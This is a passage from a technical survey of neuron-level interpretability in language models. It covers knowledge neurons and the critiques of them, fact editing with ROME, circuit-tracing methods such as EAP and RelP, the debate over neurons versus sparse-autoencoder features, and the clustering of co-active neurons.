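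The changes are relative, so a 29% decrease would lower a probability from 0.60 to 0.43. That is a large effect for four neurons out of 36,864. However, the baseline is weak, since it mostly selects neurons that are highly active regardless of the input. The suppression test is also close to circular, because attribution selects neurons by estimating how much the probability would fall without them.

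In a more independent test, Dai and colleagues collected new sentences from the web and masked a word in each. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 for sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object, with the object masked, compared with 0.019 for sentences with only the subject and −0.018 for random ones. For the Irish example, the strongest activation (6.36) came from a sentence that described Dublin as the capital and largest city, and the weakest (−0.30) came from one about enjoying the "Dublin experience". So the neurons were more active for sentences that express the fact than for at least some that only mention the same two places. But the large difference in the averages could also come from neurons that are active whenever the missing word is "Dublin".

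They also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' value vectors $v_i$. To replace an old answer $t$ with a new answer $t'$, they used

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \mathbf{t} + 8\,\mathbf{t}' ,$$

where $\mathbf t$ and $\mathbf t'$ are the vectors BERT uses to represent the two words. With about four neurons per fact, BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. This shows that the neurons are a good place to insert an answer. It is weaker evidence that they held the old one, because adding a strong push towards "Rome" to any neuron that is active on the prompt could have a similar effect.

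To erase a whole relation, they zeroed the value vectors of the 20 neurons identified most often across its facts. Perplexity on place of birth rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by only 1%. But a perplexity of 1,450 means BERT was already about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,450 equally likely words, so it had little knowledge to erase. Of the four relations they tried, BERT knew citizenship best, with a perplexity of 28, and erasing it raised perplexity the least, by 37%.

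### The same procedure applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai's procedure to grammatical agreement between determiners and nouns. They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", where the answer is "those" rather than "that", and searched for the neurons behind the choice. The procedure identified one neuron in BERT's tenth layer for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and another in the eleventh layer for at least three quarters of the combinations with "this" or "that". It did not identify the first neuron for any singular combination, or the second for any plural one.

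The plural neuron also affects words that were not used to find it. When Niu and colleagues set it to zero, "two", "both" and "several" became less likely, and most singular words became more likely. The singular neuron had a weaker effect, an asymmetry similar to the one Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Because "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, Niu and colleagues suspect that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

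Grammar was about as localised as facts on every measure they tried. The procedure ended with a sharing threshold between 62% and 78% for the grammatical patterns in the main comparison, and between 52% and 81% for a selection of ParaRel relations. Both kinds of neurons were in the top layers.

Despite this, removing the neurons rarely changed BERT's choice. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the sentences used for the search, and by 2 to 3 points on three similar sets. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

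They also examined ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method by Meng and colleagues (2022) that edits the weights of an MLP in the middle of the model. ROME is much better at changing the answer to the prompt it edits, with success rates of 96% to 100% in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. The question is whether the rest of the model's behaviour changes to match, and Niu and colleagues discuss three tests of this:

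- **Symmetry.** After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".
- **Synonymy.** After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".
- **Portability.** If an edit moves someone's university education from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that the person studied in Boston and not in Dublin. Niu and colleagues cite Yao's finding that edits carried over to such consequences about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple rewordings.

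On larger datasets, ROME's symmetry and synonymy scores were far below its success rate on the edited prompts. Its grammar edits were equally narrow. Changing "are" to "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers" had no effect on the same sentence about pilots. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", or regularities in the words the model produces, and that these aren't knowledge.

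### How far the critique goes

The grammar result shows that Dai's procedure finds neurons that push the model towards particular words, whether or not a stored fact is the reason. Another result in Niu's appendix supports this. When the blank was the noun ("that grocery ___"), the search in BERT returned more than twenty neurons for each grammatical number instead of one. The neurons therefore seem to be tied to particular output words, because if a neuron represented grammatical number in general, it shouldn't matter much whether the model has to choose between four determiners or hundreds of nouns.

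Geva's key-value account never limited the values to facts, so a network that stores grammatical patterns as well as facts can still be called a memory. But this also means that finding a few influential neurons for "Dublin" is no special evidence that they hold a fact about Ireland.

The failure to change the top answer is easier to explain. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 and its closest rival has 0.10, a 29% cut lowers the right answer only to about 0.43, still well ahead. Given Dai's numbers, we should therefore expect suppression to usually leave the answer unchanged. The fact might also be spread over many more neurons, with the procedure finding only the most influential. In that case, the most striking part of the original claim, that a handful of neurons is enough, would no longer hold.

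The ROME tests are weaker evidence about Dai's neurons, because ROME doesn't select individual neurons. A stored fact could also fail the symmetry test. If the model uses one entry to get from "capital of Canada" to "Ottawa" and another to get from "Ottawa" to "Canada", editing one would leave the other intact. Niu and colleagues also count it as a failure that GPT-2 XL continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" after the edit. This is unfair, because a person who believed that Canada's capital was called Rome might say the same. The toothache example is more damaging, because if the model had one stored fact about who treats toothache, and the edit had changed it, "tooth pain" should have led to a lawyer too. Either the model holds several associations or the edit added a new one for the exact word "toothache".

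### Neurons that change with the wording

Dai's filter assumes that a fact's neurons stay the same when the wording changes. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They identified neurons for each wording separately and measured how many recurred. If $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of neurons for wording $i$, the consistency score of a fact is

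$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\big|\{n : n \text{ is in more than one } \mathcal N_i\}\big|}{\big|\bigcup_i \mathcal N_i\big|}.$$

For example, if three wordings gave the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4}, only neuron 2 would recur and the score would be 1/4. The measure is lenient because a neuron counts as recurring even if it appears for only two wordings out of eight or nine.

Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score was below a cut-off, and repeated the analysis with three versions of integrated gradients, including Dai's. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but the scores are low. With Dai's version, the reported figures imply an average score of about 0.13 across all facts in GPT-2 and 0.05 in Llama 3. The facts that counted as consistent in Llama 3 averaged 0.16.

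They then tried to erase facts by setting the corresponding MLP weights to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the neurons for one wording had a success score of 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts on other wordings to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. So for most facts, erasing the neurons for one wording has little effect on the others, and erasing the neurons for all wordings damages the model.

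Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons are tied to the query rather than to the fact, a view they call query localization. They also propose that attention selects which neurons to use. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for a query, the activations of that query's neurons fell, while those of neurons for other wordings barely changed. The first claim has good support, but the second is less convincing because information about Ireland can reach the position where the model answers only through attention. Weakening attention should therefore reduce the activity of any neuron that depends on this information, whether or not attention selects neurons.

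The finding also led to a better way of choosing neurons. For each neuron, Chen and colleagues take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its scores over all wordings, and compute

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \beta_1 \mu - \beta_2 \sigma ,$$

with two adjustable weights. This favours neurons that score highly on every wording. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the neurons it selects had a success score of 0.30 on other wordings and raised perplexity by only 9%. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) likewise warns that a single prompt may locate a fact inaccurately, and recommends several queries in several languages.

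A fact might also have several neurons or sets of neurons, any one of which is enough for the model to give the answer. Members of the same research group had described such cases a year earlier in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a study of multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that perform the same function. In their illustration, a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, has little effect, but suppressing all five makes the model lose the answer.

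A set of neurons is degenerate if suppressing only part of it lowers the probability of the answer by no more than a small threshold, but suppressing the whole set lowers it by more than a large one. Ten neurons have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and the number roughly doubles with every neuron added, so Chen and colleagues searched only the 45 pairs. This search misses any fact with three interchangeable neurons, because removing two of them would still leave one.

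Defenders can also argue that suppression so rarely changes the top answer because the edit may miss degenerate neurons that serve as backups. This is testable because removing every copy should erase the fact while leaving the rest of the model mostly unharmed. The attempt to erase the neurons of all wordings in Llama 3 didn't achieve this, but the combined set probably included many neurons unrelated to the fact, so the damage doesn't rule out backups.

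The 2023 study also changed the starting point of the integral from zero to the neuron's activation when a blank or an end-of-text marker replaces one word of the query. It repeats this for each word and adds up the scores. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) chose this version as the most precise of the neuron methods it compared, though it argues that researchers should study features instead of neurons.

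### Larger models and longer answers

Dai's method requires a one-word answer, which excludes most questions people ask a language model. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) avoids this limit with a method called Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA), which turns questions into multiple choice. The answers can be whole sentences, but the model only has to produce the letter of the right option, so the letter's probability is easy to compute.

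They applied it to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which has gated neurons. They computed integrated gradients for one of the two factors in the activation, $x \cdot g_i$ in the earlier notation, and summed the scores over three prompt templates with the options shuffled. Zeroing or doubling this factor zeroes or doubles the neuron's whole activation.

The main addition is a penalty for neurons that turn up for many questions. Each question first gets a coarse list of high-scoring neurons. If there are $|C|$ such lists and a neuron appears on $c$ of them, QRNCA multiplies its score by

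$$\log \frac{|C|}{c + 1}.$$

With 552 questions, a neuron on a single list gets a factor of 5.6, while a neuron on 275 lists gets 0.7. The method then takes the top 20 neurons and removes "common neurons", which appear on more than 30% of the lists. Many common neurons promote punctuation, frequent words such as "and", or the option letters. This leaves an average of 13 to 15 neurons per question.

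To test the neurons, Chen, Dejl and Toni measured how much changing them affected the right answer to their own question, and divided this by the effect on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means that the neurons matter no more to their own question than to any other. These are the ratios for suppression on 552 school-level science, mathematics and geography questions and on 600 factual questions in six languages:

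| Method | School subjects | Six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Dai's method, adapted to multiple choice | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| QRNCA without the penalty | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| QRNCA with common neurons left in | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Full QRNCA | 5.6 | 36.0 |

On school subjects, the adapted version of Dai's method found neurons that were no more relevant to their own question than to unrelated ones. Almost all of QRNCA's advantage comes from discarding neurons that appear regardless of the question, which suggests that many neurons with high raw attribution scores in a larger model are general-purpose. But a high ratio doesn't imply a large effect. Suppressing or boosting the QRNCA neurons flipped the model's answer in only 12.6% to 24.8% of cases, compared with 1.4% to 16.0% for Dai's method.

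The multiple-choice format also limits the conclusion, because recognising the right sentence among four is easier than writing it and may use different neurons. The neurons identified for different school subjects overlapped by 35% to 49%, compared with 2% to 13% for different languages. Chen, Dejl and Toni take this to mean that single neurons hold concepts from several subjects, but some of the shared neurons may help compare the options.

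### Evidence from 2026

Researchers still use Dai's attribution method. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for instance, uses it to find neurons linked to a model's knowledge about social bias, then strengthens those neurons to make the model less biased. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) retested the original claim, but on GPT-2 Small, a small and old model. It applied Dai's attribution to the last layer, using 20 factual prompts, and examined the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt.

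Eight neurons each appeared on the lists for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of a prompt's 20 neurons belonged to a group of 27 that Balogh had already identified as controlling general features of the output, where chance would give about 0.2. Setting a prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that the neurons adjust a prediction that attention has already assembled, rather than store facts.

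Niu's results on grammar give some unplanned support to this. Their appendix lists five GPT-2 neurons for masculine pronouns, and three of them (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer) are among the five that Balogh found make common words such as "the" and "in" more likely. Dai's procedure thus selected the same neurons for capital cities and for "himself", which is hard to explain if those neurons store information about either.

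The 8-point increase is puzzling because a positive attribution score means that setting the neuron to zero should lower the probability of the right answer, at least when the other neurons stay as they are. The probability can rise only if the 20 neurons interact strongly when removed together, or if the ranking includes neurons with large negative scores. Balogh's test also covers only the last layer, where general-purpose neurons are most likely. QRNCA's common neurons in Llama 2 were mainly in the last layer too, while its more specific neurons were in the middle layers and near the end.

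The most favourable recent evidence for localised knowledge comes from a different method and concerns whole entities instead of single facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models for neurons that respond consistently to one entity, such as Paris, across many prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, these neurons were in the early layers. Suppressing them made the model lose facts about that entity in particular, and activating a single one was often enough to steer the model towards recalling those facts. The other six models also had candidate neurons in early layers, but intervening on them had weaker and less consistent effects. Dai and colleagues found neurons mostly in the top layers. This difference may be partly because they scored neurons only at the position of the blank, so their method couldn't detect a neuron that acts earlier in the sentence, at the word "Ireland".

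## Tracing circuits through components and neurons

Dai's attribution method scored neurons at a single position in the sentence and ignored how they affect one another. Circuit tracing scores units at every position, and often the connections between them. Researchers first choose a behaviour and a metric for it. They pair each prompt with a slightly altered one that calls for a different answer, score the network's nodes or edges on these pairs, and discard those with low scores. Then they test the remaining circuit on pairs they did not use in the search.

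Subject-verb agreement is a common test case. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for it in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, with four kinds of sentences:

| Task | Prompt and verb | Altered prompt and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents / are | The parent / is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers / like | The athlete that the manager / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like / does | The athletes that the managers like / do |
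| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars / have | The secretary near the cars / has |

The metric is the logit difference between the two verbs.

### Patching one part at a time

Activation patching measures a node's effect directly. The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt $x'$ and records the activations, then runs it on the original prompt $x$ with one node's activation replaced by the recorded value. If $m$ is the logit difference, the effect of node $v$ is

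$$m(x) - m\big(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x')\big).$$

Patching is a form of ablation, but it finds only the nodes that behave differently on the two prompts, so the choice of altered prompts helps determine which neurons end up in the circuit. In the dog example, copying neuron B's activation from "The dog" into "The dogs" lowers the logit difference from +2 to −2, so B's effect is 4. Copying neuron C's activation changes nothing, because C is equally active on both prompts, even though it produces the default "is". Similarly, both versions of the last sentence in the table contain "cars", so patching will miss most neurons that respond only to that word.

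Patching is also slow, because each node requires its own run of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,056 components (32 attention heads and one MLP in each of 32 layers), which is manageable, but a five-token prompt has about 2.3 million neuron nodes. This is one reason early circuits consisted of whole components.

To test an edge from $u$ to $v$, researchers change only the input to $v$. That input is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so they can subtract $u(x)$ from it and add $u(x')$, while every other component still receives $u(x)$.

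*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) automates the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, patching each node's incoming edges one by one. If patching an edge changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the edge patched. Otherwise, it restores the edge. In GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for a task that involves comparing years, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

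ACDC is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an edge it has removed. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is enough. Patching the first changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Patching the second now destroys the behaviour, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but leaves out the backup edge, and which edge it leaves out depends on the order in which ACDC visits them.

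### Estimating every effect at once

Gradients make it possible to estimate all these effects together. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy described in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2024), multiplies the change in a component's output by the slope of the metric at the place where the next component reads it:

$$\mathrm{EAP}(u \to v) = \big(u(x) - u(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}(v)} .$$

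Here $u(x)$ is the vector that $u$ adds to the residual stream, and $\mathrm{in}(v)$ is the input to $v$. Two forward passes give the differences for every component, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. For a single neuron, the score is the change in its activation times the slope of the metric with respect to that activation.

A slope at one point can be misleading if the output has levelled off, as it can for knowledge neurons. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the slope over $n$ mixtures of the two prompts' token vectors:

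$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u \to v) = \big(u(x) - u(x')\big) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\big)}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}(v)} .$$

This is accurate only if $u$'s output changes at a steady rate as one prompt turns into the other. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 2, and stays at 1 in the second half, where the slope is 0. The neuron contributes 2 × 1 = 2, but the formula multiplies an average slope of 1 by a total change of 1 and gets 1. Arora and colleagues point out that an older method, conductance, avoids this error by multiplying the slope at each step by the change in that step. Marks's version, which they use for neurons, instead moves the neuron's own activation from its value on $x'$ to its value on $x$ and keeps the prompt fixed.

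Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time as Jafari and colleagues (2025), who published it under that name. The forward pass is the normal one. In the backward pass, RelP treats some of the quantities that the model has just computed as constants, so that the gradient can't flow through them:

| Operation | Normal formula | What RelP freezes |
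|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which rescales the vector before a block reads it | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | The denominator |
| Swish, the nonlinearity in gated neurons | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | The factor $\sigma(z)$ |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$ | The weights $A_{qk}$, which determine how much each earlier token contributes |

The score has the same form as before, but it uses the gradient of this simplified model:

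$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}(x)}{\partial v} .$$

Freezing $\sigma(z)$ replaces the slope of the curve at the current point with the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point. In the earlier example, where the output levelled off at 1 while the neuron's activation was 2, this line has a slope of 0.5. Multiplying the slope by the activation gives a score of 1, which is the neuron's full effect. Integrated gradients gave the same score, but RelP computes it without intermediate steps.

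Gated neurons need one more correction because, even with $\sigma$ frozen, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. If they are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, but multiplying each factor by its own gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. Without this "half rule", an attribution would double each time its path went through a gated MLP.

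These are the costs for each pair of prompts:

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass for every node or edge |
| ACDC | One forward pass for every edge |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG with 10 steps | About ten forward and ten backward passes |
| RelP | Two forward passes and one backward pass |

RelP's main weakness is that it treats attention weights as constants in the backward pass, so it ignores a neuron's effect on where later heads attend. For example, if a neuron marks "secretaries" as the subject, and this makes a later head attend to that word instead of "cars", RelP doesn't count that contribution. This only affects the search for a circuit, since researchers test the resulting circuit on the original model. If the missing neurons are important, the circuit should do badly in that test.

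RelP's advantage appears when a circuit's nodes are neurons, but it has no clear lead when they are whole attention heads and MLPs, as in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. On that benchmark, Arora and colleagues measured how far a circuit's faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. In Llama 3.1, the best variant of RelP had an average error of 0.08 over five tasks, the same as plain EAP, compared with 0.10 for EAP-IG and 0.74 for random scores. Even when the nodes are neurons, RelP and EAP-IG can identify different neurons as important.

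### An agreement circuit of 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues used the agreement benchmark to find which kind of node gives the smallest circuits. For each of the four tasks, they scored nodes in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of prompts and kept those with the highest scores. They then replaced the activation of every other node of the same kind with its mean and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes.

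The hundredfold advantage of neurons over coordinates of the MLP's output was found using integrated gradients, which still produced somewhat larger circuits from neurons than from sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, the two kinds of circuit were about the same size, and about 200 neurons, less than 0.01% of the nodes in a five-token prompt, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness scores.

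The distribution of the scores helps explain the difference between neurons and MLP outputs. A few neurons had very high scores and together accounted for most of the effect. High-scoring neurons were also spread over many layers, whereas the highest-scoring coordinates of the MLP outputs were almost all in the last two layers.

Arora and colleagues also ran the search without altered prompts, which is closer to how behaviours with no clear opposite would have to be studied. They used zero as the baseline, so a neuron's score was its whole activation times the gradient. Circuits made of neurons were still much smaller than those made of MLP outputs, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. In the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, neuron circuits were again about as small as feature circuits or not much larger.

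The 40 test pairs come from the same templates as the 300 training pairs, so they don't show whether the circuit also handles agreement in other kinds of sentences. The test also ablated only neurons, so the circuit still relies on the attention heads, for example to carry the subject's grammatical number from "secretaries" to "cars".

Arora and colleagues looked at what neurons respond to in a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural. One responds to plural nouns in several languages, including English acronyms like "EVs". At "cars", the highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the last few layers and related to the upcoming verb. One is active before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch. This fits a simple mechanism in which early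 neurons detect the subject's number, attention carries it forward, and late neurons turn it into a preference for one verb.

To support such an account, you need the edges too. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave them up to 500,000 possible edges per prompt. For a source neuron $s$ and a target neuron $t$, they estimated how much of the target's activation comes from the source and multiplied this share by the target's own score:

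$$\mathrm{Flow}(s \to t) = \frac{\mathrm{RelP}(s \to t)}{v_t(x)}\,\mathrm{RelP}(t) .$$

If a neuron supplies 40% of another neuron's activation, and that neuron contributes 0.5 to the logits, the edge gets a flow of 0.2.

They compared two versions of this score. The first counts every path from $s$ to $t$, including paths through other neurons. The second blocks the gradient at the MLPs in between, so it counts only direct influence. The second version worked better, probably because the first counts the same influence several times. In a chain where $s$ affects $u$ and $u$ affects $t$, the first version adds an edge from $s$ to $t$ that duplicates the other two.

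The best edge circuits reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues describe this as 10% of the candidates, though it would be 20% of the 500,000 they give as the maximum. Two hundred neurons may be enough to reproduce the behaviour, but explaining how they work together is much harder, because no one can read a diagram with 100,000 edges.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

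The Dallas question tests whether a neuron circuit can reveal intermediate steps. To answer it, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin without writing "Texas". Anthropic had already used learned features to study this question in one of its own models. Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would show the same steps.

They had no altered prompts for this task, so they used the zero baseline again. The metric was the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They also removed 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. This left the 257 neurons from which they picked 23 for the six groups by hand, using descriptions that a language model had written for each neuron:

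| Group | Neurons | Examples of what the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood; the word in several languages |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4, a technique called steering. This changed the model's top answer for all but one group, and they report that the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" pair led the model to answer with another state's capital. Steering the "state" group did not change the answer despite the group's high attribution score, so either other neurons can perform the same function or the group's label is wrong.

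Arora and colleagues scaled the activation of a layer 23 neuron in the "say a capital" group from zero to twice its normal value. Doing so could switch most answers from the capital to the state. According to its description, the neuron responds to "is" in text about state capitals.

Learned features give a similar result. In Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, a guide to an online tool for exploring circuits, suppressing a group of "capital" features on a version of the Dallas prompt makes the model answer "Texas". In both cases, the model seems to complete the first step and skip the second. This alone doesn't prove that the model normally uses Texas to reach Austin. The experiment that suppressed "Texas" is better evidence for that, because it also changed the capital.

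The weak point is that Arora and colleagues picked the neurons by hand. They call it striking that their six groups match Anthropic's categories, but they knew those categories when they sorted the neurons, and they left out 234 of the 257. Their labels are also more precise than the neuron descriptions support. Neither of the two "Dallas" neurons has a description that singles out Dallas, so they might do the same thing for Houston. The team also chose the multiplier separately for each group, which makes it easier to find one that produces the expected answer. They later automated the grouping, which removes some of these choices.

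Their own study of addition shows why it is risky to choose neurons by their descriptions. They ran RelP on 10,000 problems, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a neuron scores higher on a random problem whose answer ends in a given digit than on a random problem whose answer does not. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score gives no information about the digit, and values near 0 or 1 mean it gives a lot.

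Each of the ten digits had at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. One neuron, described as responding to the word "and" before lists, had an AUROC of 0.999 for answers ending in 1. Arora and colleagues would probably have discarded this neuron if they had selected neurons for this circuit as they did for Dallas.

They also checked whether the method finds patterns where none should exist. A model that works in base 10 should not need to track an answer's remainder when divided by 3 or 7, and for these divisors the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. So the last-digit neurons are unlikely to be a chance result of searching so many candidates.

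### Features or neurons

Many researchers think that neurons are the wrong unit for circuits because so many of them are polysemantic. They use sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$, converts it into a much longer list of features $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad x = \hat{x}(f) + \varepsilon .$$

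A sparse autoencoder is trained to keep most features at zero and the error $\varepsilon$ small. As a result, each feature tends to respond to a narrower range of text than a neuron does. Transcoders are similar, but they learn to predict an MLP's output from its input rather than reconstruct a single vector.

Marks and colleagues argued for using these features in circuits because a person who understands each node can act on the circuit. They removed features that a human judged irrelevant to a classifier's task, and the classifier generalised better. They also built a pipeline that found thousands of circuits without anyone specifying a behaviour first.

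Features also have drawbacks. They require training an autoencoder, and the features it learns are only an approximation. The part of the activations it fails to reconstruct, $\varepsilon$, has no interpretation but can still affect the output. One concept can split into several narrower features in a larger autoencoder. Features can also absorb each other. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" may not activate on "short" because a separate "short" feature covers it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, add that autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations, not to capture the model's computation.

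Neurons avoid these problems because they are already part of the model. Arora and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons, since researchers compared features with coordinates of the MLP's output, which give far larger circuits than neurons do. Their own comparison, if anything, favored features, because it let a feature circuit include the error term as one node, although that term is an entire vector with no interpretation. So small circuits no longer seem to require learned features, at least for agreement.

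But a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which learned features scored higher than neurons on standard interpretability tests, with transcoder features scoring highest. It also argues that many transcoder features are neurons "in disguise". If so, research on neurons and research on features may sometimes be describing the same units.

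*Sparse Transformer* (2026) suggests that ordinary neurons can be hard to describe. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used only that description to judge which of 20 passages activated the neuron. Its accuracy was 0.866 for a model built so that only a limited number of neurons can be active at once. This was 43% higher than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies an accuracy of about 0.61 for ordinary neurons, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

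Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In an essay published in October 2026, he argued that most neurons only look polysemantic because researchers have misread them. For example, one neuron in a language model responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", which seem unrelated until you see how each leads to the next. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that, in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his estimate as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, whereas his 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

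Those figures come from different methods and standards, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the jump from 1.7% to 90% as like-for-like. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that some of his examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also worries that explaining part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron might do something else in combination with others. This second objection is more serious for circuits, because a minor function that barely matters in an audit of single neurons could still matter to a circuit that depends on it.

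It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour small groups of neurons can account for. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of up to 128 neurons that recur across prompts and tested them on 10 million new prompts. On 10.3% of these, a group could account for the MLP contribution of at least one layer. When they required at least twelve layers, the share fell to 3.3%. The remaining prompts may depend on computations involving many neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups. One nine-neuron group that passed selects "is" or "are" after "there", so agreement may be one of the behaviours that small groups of neurons explain best.

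## Clustering neurons that are active together

Unlike circuit tracing, clustering doesn't require researchers to choose a behaviour first. They run the model on some text, record every neuron's activity and group the neurons whose activity is similar, without looking at what the model outputs. This can find groups that nobody thought to look for, but it can't show what those groups do. Only one of the three main studies described here then removed its groups from the model.

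### From activations to clusters

The raw material is a matrix of neurons by inputs. Here is a made-up one with four neurons and five inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| d | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| e | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The first step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of neurons. Each neuron's average activation is 2, so neuron 1 differs from its average by (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and neuron 2 by (−1, −2, 0, 2, 1). The products of the paired differences add up to 8. The squared differences add up to 10 for each neuron, so the correlation is 8/10 = 0.8.

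The next step turns each correlation $r$ into a distance, usually $1 - |r|$. This ignores the sign, so two neurons with a correlation of $-1$ have a distance of 0. The alternative is $1 - r$, which puts them as far apart as possible.

| Pair | Correlation | Distance, ignoring the sign | Distance, keeping the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
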